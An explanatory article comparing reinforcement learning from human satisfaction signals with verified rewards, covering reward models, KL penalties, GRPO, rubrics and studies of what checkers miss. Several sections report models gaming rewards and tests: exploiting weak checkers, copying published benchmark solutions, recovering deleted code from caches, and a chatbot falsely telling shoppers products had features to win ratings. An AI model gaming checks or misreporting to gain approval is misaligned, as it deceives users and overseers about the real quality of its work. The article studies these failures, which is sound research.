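# Learning from human satisfaction when correctness cannot be verified

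## What it means to train on satisfaction when nothing can be checked

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two broad phases. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Developers then score the model's own outputs and train it to produce ones that score higher. A program can score the outputs for some tasks, but for many others the only evidence of quality is how people respond. For those tasks, developers use satisfaction signals, which are signs that a person liked or used an output, such as a high rating, a copied paragraph or a continued conversation.

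Suppose an assistant receives two requests. A programmer asks it to fix a function that should count the days between two dates but miscounts whenever 29 February falls between them. A man whose sister is getting married on Saturday asks it for a two-minute toast.

A trainer can score the fix by running the new code on a set of tests, with a program that returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. That number is a verified reward, meaning a reward set by a procedure that checks the output rather than by anyone's opinion. For the toast, code can count the words and confirm that both names appear, but it cannot tell whether the joke about the groom's cooking is funny. To find that out, the trainer has to ask people to judge the toast, or look at whether the brother copied it, asked for another, or gave up.

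*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable when there is a definitive ground truth to measure an output against, and non-verifiable when the criteria are subjective, as with aesthetics or creativity. Much real use is non-verifiable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In its sample of customers' prompts, about 57% were open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. These were early customers, mostly trying the model out in a web interface, so the proportions may not match current use.

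### From a reward to a changed model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and scoring the results. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a thermostat that starts out switching the heater on and off at random. It receives a higher reward whenever the room ends up near the target temperature, and over many attempts it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold.

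Training a language model adjusts its policy, the rule that assigns a probability to each possible output given the prompt. For the brother's request, the policy might produce four different toasts, sampled according to those probabilities. Each toast receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make toasts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely, and moves on to the next prompt.

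Lambert points out several ways this differs from textbook reinforcement learning, and two matter here. First, the thermostat gets a long series of rewards as the room warms and cools, whereas a toast usually gets one number for the whole text. A high number doesn't show whether the opening line or the closing one was responsible. Second, the language model starts from a pre-trained model that can already write, rather than from random behaviour, and careless training can damage that ability.

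Trainers therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Write *x* for the prompt, *y* for the output, *r* for the reward, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. The quantity that training pushes up, averaged over prompts and sampled outputs, is

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

Suppose the starting model would write a particular toast once in 1,000 tries and the trained policy writes it once in 10. The ratio is 100, its natural logarithm is about 4.6, and with β set at 0.1 the penalty takes 0.46 off the toast's reward. The toast can only become that common if its reward exceeds those of the alternatives by enough to offset the penalty. The average of this logarithm over outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human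 Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, that the penalty matters most when the reward is imperfect, because without it the policy may drift towards outputs that exploit the reward's weaknesses. Raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose is called reward hacking. The penalty limits how far the policy can go in that direction but does not correct the reward itself.

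A program supplies *r* for the failing function, but a person would have to read every sample of the toast, and a training run produces far too many. The usual solution is a reward model, a second model trained on human judgments or behaviour to predict how people would receive a new output. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A model with 6 billion parameters learned from these rankings to give each output a single score, using a statistical formula for comparisons. The policy then trained against those scores on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. So while the policy trains, its reward is a prediction of what someone would have preferred.

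Current training mixes the two kinds of reward. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training combines verified rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert uses this Chinese reasoning model as a reference case.

It matters whose judgments the reward model learns to predict. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as annotators, screened them with a test and gave them detailed instructions for judging outputs. Because the annotators were not the customers who would use the outputs, they had to guess what the customer wanted from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the guess could be wrong. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues describe the resulting model as aligned to a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and not to human values in any wider sense.

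The main argument for learning from users directly is that they have needs of their own. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, argues that at scale, real users' goals and values often differ from those of expert annotators. But users follow no guidelines, usually leave no feedback, and sometimes give it in bad faith. Having a need also doesn't make someone a good judge of whether an output meets it. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that a learned reward is limited by its raters and that non-experts cannot certify expert quality, which applies to annotators and users alike.

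### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

People who say that a task has no ground truth can mean quite different things, and the differences decide what would improve the reward.

Sometimes there is no fact beyond people's judgments. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots, and asks which is better. No answer key could exist for that question. Such judgments need not be arbitrary, though, because readers' tastes overlap enough to predict. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where members write fiction to a prompt and vote for what they like. A reward model trained on the votes picked the more popular of two unseen stories 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All the pairs had a clear gap in votes, so accuracy would probably be lower on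 close calls.

In other cases there is a correct answer, but the person giving feedback doesn't know it yet. Career advice, for example, turns out well or badly months after the user has rated the conversation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small version of this problem, in which a shopper played by a language model asks a chatbot which of three products to buy. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the shopper can't. In one case the shopper wanted a screen with 8K resolution. None of the products had one, but a chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation said that two of them did. As this training continued, the shoppers' ratings rose while the value of what they bought fell, until they would have been better off buying nothing.

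Sometimes the right answer depends on the person. A good summary is a paragraph long for someone deciding whether to read a document and three pages long for someone who has to present it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then remarks that it should be vegan. The recipe wasn't wrong, but the assistant lacked hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgment but is missing from the data. They collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a model decide which of them held a lesson for every user asking the same question. The model judged that 47.9% did, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. Some of the remaining feedback reflects personal taste, and some contains nothing anyone could act on. A trainer who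 applied every correction to everybody would teach the model to give vegan recipes to people who hadn't asked for them.

More raters help with the goldfish poems, because the reward should capture what readers like. They would not have helped the shopper, because the same false claim would have fooled them too. Somebody had to look at the table or wait for the delivery. For the summary, pooling raters can make things worse. If half of them want 100 words and half want 500, a 300-word summary may suit no one. A single request can involve all three problems. Whether the toast's joke is funny is a matter of judgment, whether the groom's grandmother will like it is a fact that nobody can check until Saturday, and how sentimental the toast should be depends on what the brother wants.

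### Choice, satisfaction, preference and welfare

Even when the right person gives feedback at the right time, the signal can track different things. If the brother copies the toast, he has made a choice. He may also feel satisfaction, the pleasure or relief of reading something usable. His considered preference is what he would want if he knew the relevant facts and had thought it over, perhaps after reading the toast aloud and hearing how long it is. His welfare is what is actually good for him, which here includes how the evening goes and how his sister feels about the speech.

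Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates three of these as possible goals for an AI system: revealed preferences (those a person's behaviour shows), informed preferences, and interest or well-being. Philosophers and economists have long argued for keeping them apart. People choose things that harm them, through ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future steeply. Their wants also adapt to their circumstances, so someone who has had little may ask for little. Full information would fix only some of this, because a perfectly informed person can still want something self-destructive. Choices alone also cannot settle which preferences a person has, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same behaviour equally well.

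Limiting people to the answers shown makes the problem worse, because they may choose one without much liking it. Lambert notes in the textbook's chapter on preference data that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives, and all of them may be bad.

There are two serious objections to training on considered preference, which looks like the natural target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about those deeper things rather than the goal itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further and holds that people form preferences partly while talking to the system. If so, a system could score well by shaping what its users come to want, and we could not tell this from good service by measuring how well their preferences were satisfied. Training on welfare avoids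 this difficulty, but somebody other than the user may end up deciding what is good for them. Gabriel's reply is that people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, relationships and so on) than about most questions of value. That seems right for physical health, but it helps much less with deciding what tone a toast should take.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows that two of the four can diverge in real people. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in Britain and had most of them spend 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models. A control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three quarters of the advised group reported having followed the advice,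 and more than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. This is a very strong signal of acceptance, yet the advised group's well-being was no better than the control group's.

This evidence is limited because it comes from a single conversation, and both the advice-following and the well-being were self-reported. Almost 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice from the chat, which suggests that "following advice" includes some fairly undemanding behaviour. Acceptance and well-being also sometimes rose together. When the model had details about the person, people followed its advice somewhat more often and reported higher well-being than those who got advice that wasn't personalised. Still, the trial shows that the high rate of acceptance isn't proof of benefit, even though a trainer who rewarded followed advice would have scored most of these conversations as successes.

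### The path from an act to a reward

The brother's click leads to a change in the model through four steps: what the person does, what the developer records, what the developer infers from the record, and what training optimises. The table shows these steps for three kinds of signal.

| | Annotators' rankings (Ouyang and colleagues) | Readers' votes (Fein and colleagues) | Heart reactions (Han and colleagues) |
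|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Ranks four to nine outputs under guidelines | Upvotes a story | Adds a heart to a chatbot's reply |
| Record | The order of the outputs | Vote totals and posting dates | 1 for a heart, 0 for none |
| Inference | A score for any output | Which of two stories readers prefer | The chance that a reply would get a heart |
| Target of optimisation | The score, less the penalty for drift | The best-scoring of 64 generated stories | That chance, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety |

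Information can be lost at each step. The record includes a user's heart but not the reason for it. A missing heart becomes a 0, even if the user was delighted and moved on without leaving one.

The inference can go wrong in less obvious ways, and the story votes needed two corrections. A story posted early has longer to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A reward model trained without the correction for posting date was less accurate despite having far more data, and one trained without the correction for length strongly preferred the longer story.

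Training then optimises the inferred signal, including any errors the inference did not remove. The heart, the vote and the ranking are all measurable proxies for what developers want, and Han and colleagues state that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction. How much a flaw in a proxy matters depends on its use. A reward model that favours longer stories will make some mistakes when it only sorts stories people have already written, but a policy trained against it is rewarded for writing longer ones.

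## How a verified reward and a satisfaction reward differ

The same algorithm can train a model on the programmer's date function and on the brother's toast, but the rewards come from different sources. Following one training step for each shows how this affects training.

### One step with a checker

The policy writes eight different fixes for the date function, and a program runs each one against the tests. The two that pass get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0.

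A reward of 1 doesn't tell the trainer much by itself, because the policy might nearly always get this task right. Many developers therefore use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares each output with the others written for the same prompt. The result of the comparison is the output's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

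The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each passing fix has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failing fix has an advantage of about −0.58. A larger advantage pushes the policy more strongly towards that output, and a negative one pushes it away. If only one fix had passed, its advantage would have been 2.65, so rare successes count for more. If all eight had passed, or none had, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from this prompt.

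### One step with a user

The policy could also write eight toasts, but the brother will read only one. If he copies it, the trainer gets a reward of 1 for that toast and no feedback on the other seven. The trainer therefore has no group average to compare the reward with and can't tell whether he would have liked another version better. Statisticians call this bandit feedback, after the one-armed bandit, a slot machine whose player finds out only what the chosen lever pays.

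One option is to wait for more people to respond. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly in this way. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe putting a version of the model in front of users, turning their responses into rewards and updating the model. They found the signal so noisy that progress shows only in large batches. Some noise is unavoidable. The checker compared eight fixes for one problem, but live feedback comes from different people with different requests, so a fussy user can make a good output look worse than a mediocre one given to someone else.

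The other option is a reward model like the one Han and colleagues built from hearts. It can score all eight toasts, including the seven nobody will read, and GRPO then runs as before. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) calls this the direct method and notes that its predictions are biased when the reward model has the wrong form. One way to reduce the bias is to give extra weight to reactions to outputs that the old policy rarely showed. That works well when the same few options keep coming up, but toasts hardly ever repeat word for word.

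GRPO can also exaggerate small differences between predictions. Suppose the reward model gives two toasts a 72% chance of being copied and the other six a 70% chance. The mean is 70.5% and the standard deviation is about 0.87 percentage points, so the advantages are 1.73 and −0.58, the same as for the working and broken fixes. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a two-point difference in predicted approval count as much as the difference between passing and failing. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a closely related reason for leaving out the division, which is that it greatly inflates small differences in behaviour when every attempt in a group is equally correct.

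### Comparing the two signals

A passed test shows that the code gave the expected results on particular inputs, whereas a copied toast shows only that one man took the text. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that a trainer can collect people's reactions but can't calculate how probable a good reaction was, while for a checked answer the probability is 1 or 0. They also object to reducing a reaction to one number, because a correct but redundant reply and a concise one full of typos might both score 0.8 although they need different corrections.

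A verified reward is more repeatable than a satisfaction reward. A program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, according to the training handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026). For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose between pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but the researchers had selected pairs that differed substantially, so near-identical answers don't explain the changes of mind.

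Three days is too short to say much about lasting changes in taste, which are a separate problem from noise. Collecting responses from more people averages out noise but doesn't correct for a change in taste, and a reward model fitted to last year's reactions will keep rewarding what people liked last year. Test suites stay fixed, which is usually an advantage, but if the programmer's company decides that the count should include both end dates, the old tests will reject the right code.

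The most useful property of a checker for training may be that it works on outputs nobody has seen before. The policy changes with every step, so its outputs move away from the ones people judged. Tests can still run on the new code, but a reward model has to extrapolate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including cases where a learned scorer became less accurate as the policy changed.

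Cursor keeps collecting users' reactions to the current model, so speed matters. Composer's users respond within about an hour of a suggested edit, and a full cycle of collecting feedback, updating the model and testing it takes about five hours, whereas a test suite often finishes in seconds or minutes. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to arrive less often as Composer takes on longer tasks, but also to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result.

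The last difference is that an output can influence a human judge but not a program that runs tests, which, in the handbook's phrase, can't be flattered. The brother reads the toast before judging it, and a user who asks for advice also reads the argument for it. People approve of wrong answers that are persuasive enough.

### How a small bias in approval grows

Training with a drift penalty has a known optimum, which makes it possible to work out where each signal leads. Write π\* for the best policy, and as before π₀ for the starting model, *r* for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. Then

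π\*(*y*|*x*) ∝ π₀(*y*|*x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / β )

Each output's new probability is its old one multiplied by exp(reward / β), with everything rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. If Z is the rescaling constant, the average reward minus the penalty equals

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

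The first term doesn't depend on the policy π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π\* are identical, so no policy can do better than π\*. The formula for π\* is much older than language models. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

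Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 1 February to 1 March 2028, and the model has two possible answers. One is plain and gives the correct number, 29. The other has attractively presented working but gives 28, which leaves out the leap day. For illustration, assume that the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.6 and users accept it 70% of the time. The wrong answer starts at 0.4, and users accept it 80% of the time because it looks more thorough. The penalty strength β is 0.05.

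If the reward is the acceptance rate, the wrong answer's reward is 0.1 higher than the correct one's. Dividing that by β gives 2, so training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.67, to 4.9, which is a probability of about 83%. The share of correct answers falls from 60% to 17%, but acceptance rises from 74% to 78%, so a developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the training had worked.

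With a verified reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the wrong one, the correct answer leads by 1 instead. This multiplies its odds over the wrong answer by exp(1 / 0.05), or about 485 million, so the wrong answer's probability falls to roughly one in 700 million.

The strength of the penalty changes how far each signal moves the policy:

| β | Wrong answer's probability, trained on acceptance | Wrong answer's probability, trained on the verified reward |
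|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 64% | 0.003% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 42% | 20% |

A stronger penalty limits the damage from the acceptance signal, but it also removes much of the benefit of the checker. At every penalty strength, training on acceptance raises the wrong answer above its initial 40%, while training on the verified reward lowers it.

Gupta and Joshi use a measure that predicts this direction. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong outputs that a reward accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Then

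J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

When J is positive and the errors are random, training moves towards correct outputs, though more slowly than with a perfect reward. When J is zero, training favors neither correct nor wrong outputs, and when J is negative, it moves towards wrong ones. The users in the example accept 80% of wrong answers and reject 30% of correct ones, so J is −0.1. A checker that made random mistakes 10% of the time in each direction would have a J of 0.8. With that checker and β at 0.05, the probability of the wrong answer at the optimum would still be below one in ten million.

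In practice, training can work even when many rewards are randomly wrong. In one experiment in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model with 7 billion parameters still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so this tolerance is not reliable. Still, inconsistent users are less of a problem than users who consistently lean the wrong way, and collecting more feedback helps only with inconsistency.

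The example is simpler than any real training run. It has two answers, fixed acceptance rates and a policy that reaches the optimum, whereas developers usually stop training well before that point.

### What a checker leaves out

A checker tests whether code meets a specification, and the specification may leave out things people want. If the tests for the date function cover 2024 and 2028 but not 2100, a fix that treats every fourth year as a leap year will pass them, even though it wrongly counts 2100 as a leap year. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs they omit as its basic example of an imperfect check. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) The programmer may also want code that a colleague can read, which the tests don't check.

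*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a study by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs that grades each attempted fix with tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They approved only 68% of the 47 human patches that their projects had already accepted, so their standard was noisy. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, some broke other code, and some didn't properly fix the bug.

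The agents in that study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, without the feedback a human contributor would get. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. It is better evidence that the tests accepted a lot of code the maintainers would reject.

Tests can reject correct code as well as accept incorrect code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so they reject working code. Others check too little of the requested feature and pass incomplete work. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of the benchmark. These tests grade finished models, but developers also use tests of this kind as rewards in training, where the same flaws would affect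 what the model learns.

Even with an answer key, a program that checks mathematics can fail to recognise a correct answer. A checker that compares text may treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and tested them on four setups of widely used checkers. The strictest setup accepted 54% of the rewrites, and the most lenient accepted 95%. Formal proof is stricter, but a proof checker only certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

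A more accurate checker would recognize that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer, but it wouldn't help when the specification leaves out readability, so developers add other rewards. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes extra rewards for coding style and communication, along with penalties for habits such as leaving to-do lists unfinished. Cursor sometimes added more during training, for instance when the model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments. Even training a model in a highly testable skill therefore requires judgments about what people like to work with.

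### How models game a checker

A mistake in a checker does far more harm when the policy can trigger it at will. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which researchers rigged the checker to reward wrong answers that contained the word "python". The policy ended up with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 86% under a clean checker. When the trick worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn it. Language models used as checkers have similar exploitable flaws without any rigging. Some will approve a response that is just a single colon, and in one training run 94% of the policy's outputs became only the words "Thought Process:".

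Models can also game a checker that is an ordinary program. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer sorted the listed trains correctly, and some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked each answer again, since renaming breaks a list but not a real rule. GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so some of the extra reasoning went into finding the shortcut.

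Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of the same model with the same method, changing only the checker. The gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept growing with the weak checker, but stayed near zero with the checker that renamed the trains. These results all come from a single family of logic puzzles, but the controlled comparison is strong evidence that the weak checker caused the behaviour.

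*Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that Cursor's commercial model, Composer, had begun to solve most of its training problems, so the company created harder ones. For some of these, an agent receives a working codebase with a large set of tests and removes a feature while keeping the rest functional. Composer then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests determine its reward.

In one case, the deletion had left behind a cache from a Python type checker, a tool that records what kind of data each function takes and returns. Composer worked out the cache's file format and recovered the deleted function's name, inputs and output. In another, it found compiled Java code and decompiled it into readable code to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor discovered both cases with monitoring tools that use AI agents to look for such behaviour. The company gives no figure for how often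 this happened.

In these cases, unlike the "python" trick, the rebuilt code may have worked just as the tests indicated. But the exercise was meant to teach Composer to write a missing feature, and Composer got the same reward for recovering it from traces of the deleted code. An engineer who recovered a lost function signature from a cache at work might well be praised for it. Whether it counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the task, and the tests contain no information about that.

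Test scores after training have the same ambiguity. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, used an AI auditor to read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful fixes were copies of the published solution, which the model had found online or in the project's stored history. When Cursor blocked both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. OpenAI's models generally fell less, and the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. The trend may since have reversed. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

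Jackson and colleagues argue that live users offer some protection against a model that cheats. In a simulated task, cheating earns a higher score and goes unchallenged, whereas people trying to get work done will object when an edit fails. This is a fair point about failures that users notice. But the person who asked about the length of February 2028 has no reason to object to a well-explained wrong answer of 28 days, because they didn't know the answer.

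## How much of a judgment of quality can be checked or put into words

Users can't be relied on to catch a well-explained wrong answer, so a developer may prefer to describe a good answer in advance and have a machine check outputs against that description. Programs can check some parts of the description. The rest goes into a rubric, a list of criteria in ordinary language, and a second language model, the judge, scores each output on each criterion. People still shape the reward, but by choosing criteria instead of reacting to outputs.

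### From a rubric to a reward

Suppose the developer lists five criteria for a wedding toast and weights them by importance. The toast should name both members of the couple (weight 1), last about two minutes (1), include a specific memory of the bride (3), contain an affectionate joke (3) and end by inviting the guests to raise their glasses (2). Programs can handle the names and the length, and the judge gives each of the other criteria 1, 0.5 or 0. With *s*ᵢ for the score on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ for its weight, the reward is

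*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

A toast with both names, the right length, a vague memory, an affectionate joke and no invitation gets (1 + 1 + 1.5 + 3 + 0) / 10, or 0.65. The judge can score all eight toasts in a group, so GRPO runs as before.

A developer can read and change a rubric much more easily than a reward model trained on hearts. But the policy has no access to any memories of the bride, so the easiest way to earn the three points for a specific memory is to make one up. The judge finds a specific memory in the text, and only the brother knows it never happened.

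Scoring outputs one at a time also makes it hard to tell which are overused. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, had a model judge whether jokes from a Reddit forum used a move that regular readers would find low-effort or overused. It answered yes for 99% of them. Regular readers recognise a tired joke because they have seen it before, but the model saw each joke on its own.

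Some developers also automate the writing of the rubric. In RL-XAR, which Weston and colleagues described in 2026, one model writes a rubric and a judge scores texts with it. Another model then revises the instructions to widen the score gap between good and bad texts, and a policy trains against the best rubric. Spangher and colleagues rebuilt the rubric-writing part and tried it on popular and unpopular jokes. Over six rounds, the gap grew from 1.44 to 2.10 points out of 10 on the 48 jokes used for the revisions, but it did not grow on jokes held back for testing, because the later revisions had fitted the examples. Even so, the eight criteria from the first round predicted votes almost as well as 74 criteria from a much longer search.

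### Three predictors of the same judgment

To measure how much a rubric misses, Spangher and colleagues assembled 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments from software, mathematics, law and policy, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. People made these judgments for their own reasons, by merging code, accepting a paper or upvoting a story. Most of the judgments are reactions to news outlets' tweets (about 219 million) or votes on jokes (about 76 million). The researchers turned the collection into 42 prediction tasks, 28 of which have all the results needed for the main comparison.

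Each task is to predict which texts people favoured, and the researchers use three predictors. The first uses only programs that measure features of the text. The second also uses a judge's scores on written criteria. The third, called the full model, is Llama 3.1, a small open language model, trained on the texts and people's decisions about them. One version also receives the criterion scores, and the researchers use whichever version does better.

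They measure success by AUC, the area under a standard accuracy curve. It equals the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen unfavoured one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two gaps are then simple differences:

verifiability gap = AUC(programs and criteria) − AUC(programs)

articulability gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and criteria)

For votes on stories, programs alone score 0.609, programs and criteria together score 0.665, and the full model scores 0.792. The verifiability gap, between the first two scores, is 0.056, and the articulability gap, between the last two, is 0.127. Guessing scores 0.5, so the full model improves on it by 0.292. Programs and criteria together don't capture 43% of that improvement (0.127 / 0.292).

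The term "verifiability" overstates what the programs do. Only 17 of their 940 features check anything by execution, and all 17 belong to one software task, where they run a project's tests. Nearly all the others measure surface properties such as length, paragraph structure and readability. A low score for the programs is therefore weak evidence of how well a real checker would do.

Some of the criteria came from automated searches, in which a model compared favoured and unfavoured texts and proposed what separated them. Others came from a collection of 53,413 criteria that people had written for other purposes. A statistical model then learned each criterion's weight from the recorded judgments, which gives the criteria an advantage over a rubric with hand-set weights, like the one for the toast. But no expert wrote a rubric for any of the tasks, and a good editor might have thought of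 something that the searches missed.

### Results by field and by type of judgment

The table shows some of the results. Gatekeepers accept or reject each text, experts pick a few from many, and crowds vote or react. The last column gives the share of the full model's predictive success that programs and criteria miss.

| Judgment | Who decides | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full model | Share missed |
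|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming answer accepted | Gatekeeper | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |
| Code change merged | Gatekeeper | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
| Mathematics answer accepted | Gatekeeper | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 8% |
| Votes on mathematics answers | Crowd | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 26% |
| Agency responds to a public comment | Gatekeeper | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 12% |
| Paper chosen for a conference spotlight | Experts | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 36% |
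| Paper highly cited | Crowd | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Article placed on a news homepage | Experts | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 5% |
| Article on the BBC's most-read list | Crowd | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 14% |
| Very short story chosen for an annual list | Experts | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.593 | 0% |
| Votes on stories | Crowd | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |
| Votes on jokes | Crowd | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 15% |

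Academic papers have consistently large gaps. Criteria miss 39% of what the full model can predict about acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and the table gives 36% and 42% for other predictions about papers. In software and mathematics, criteria miss 12% or less on seven of nine tasks. The larger figure for merged code is provisional because the researchers had only a different, smaller model for that task, and it cut off more than half of the code changes. For votes on jokes, criteria such as misdirection followed by a reveal recover about 85% of what the full model can predict, although programs do much worse. The result for criteria surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to describe.

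Across the 28 tasks, the median share missed is about 29% for crowds, 14% for gatekeepers and 9% for experts. Editors and prize juries may have to defend their choices, which would favour reasons they can state. The share missed also tends to grow with the number of people behind a judgment, but the correlation is 0.46, so most of the variation between tasks remains unexplained.

Expert choices are also hard for all of the predictors. On the annual list of very short stories, the full model reached only 0.593, so the criteria could match it without predicting the editor's choices well. The 0% for that list therefore doesn't mean that the criteria captured the editor's taste.

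### Correct answers and accepted answers

On Mathematics Stack Exchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. Programs that test correctness predict acceptance with an AUC of 0.512, where 0.5 is chance, even though correctness ought to matter a great deal on this site. The surface measurements alone reach 0.588, and adding the correctness programs does not change that result.

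Askers probably care whether an answer is right, but if most of the answers under a question are correct, correctness can't explain why the asker picked one correct answer over another. Automatic checks of free-form mathematics are also incomplete. Solutions to competition problems allow a cleaner test, because a program can compare the final answer with a key for about 46% of them. The task there was to predict which solutions resemble the reference approach. Whether the final answer matched the key predicted this with an AUC of 0.649 by itself. Adding it to the surface measurements, which already reached 0.706, brought no improvement, apparently because the way a solution is written already indicates much of whether it is right.

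The criteria for accepted answers favour complete arguments in which every step is justified. Among accepted answers that the full model identified correctly but the criteria underrated, only 19% contained a complete derivation, compared with 56% of similar answers that both predictors got right. Some of the underrated answers were hints that left the rest to the asker. A policy trained on the criteria would learn to write out the full derivation every time, even for a student who needed only a hint.

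### Choosing between candidates

A reward model's job in training is to say which of several outputs for the same prompt is best, so Spangher and colleagues also tested that directly. They took groups of human-written texts that answered the same question or prompt, let each predictor name its favourite, and checked whether people had favoured it too. Selection regret is the cost of relying on the criteria:

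regret = hit rate of the full model − hit rate of programs and criteria

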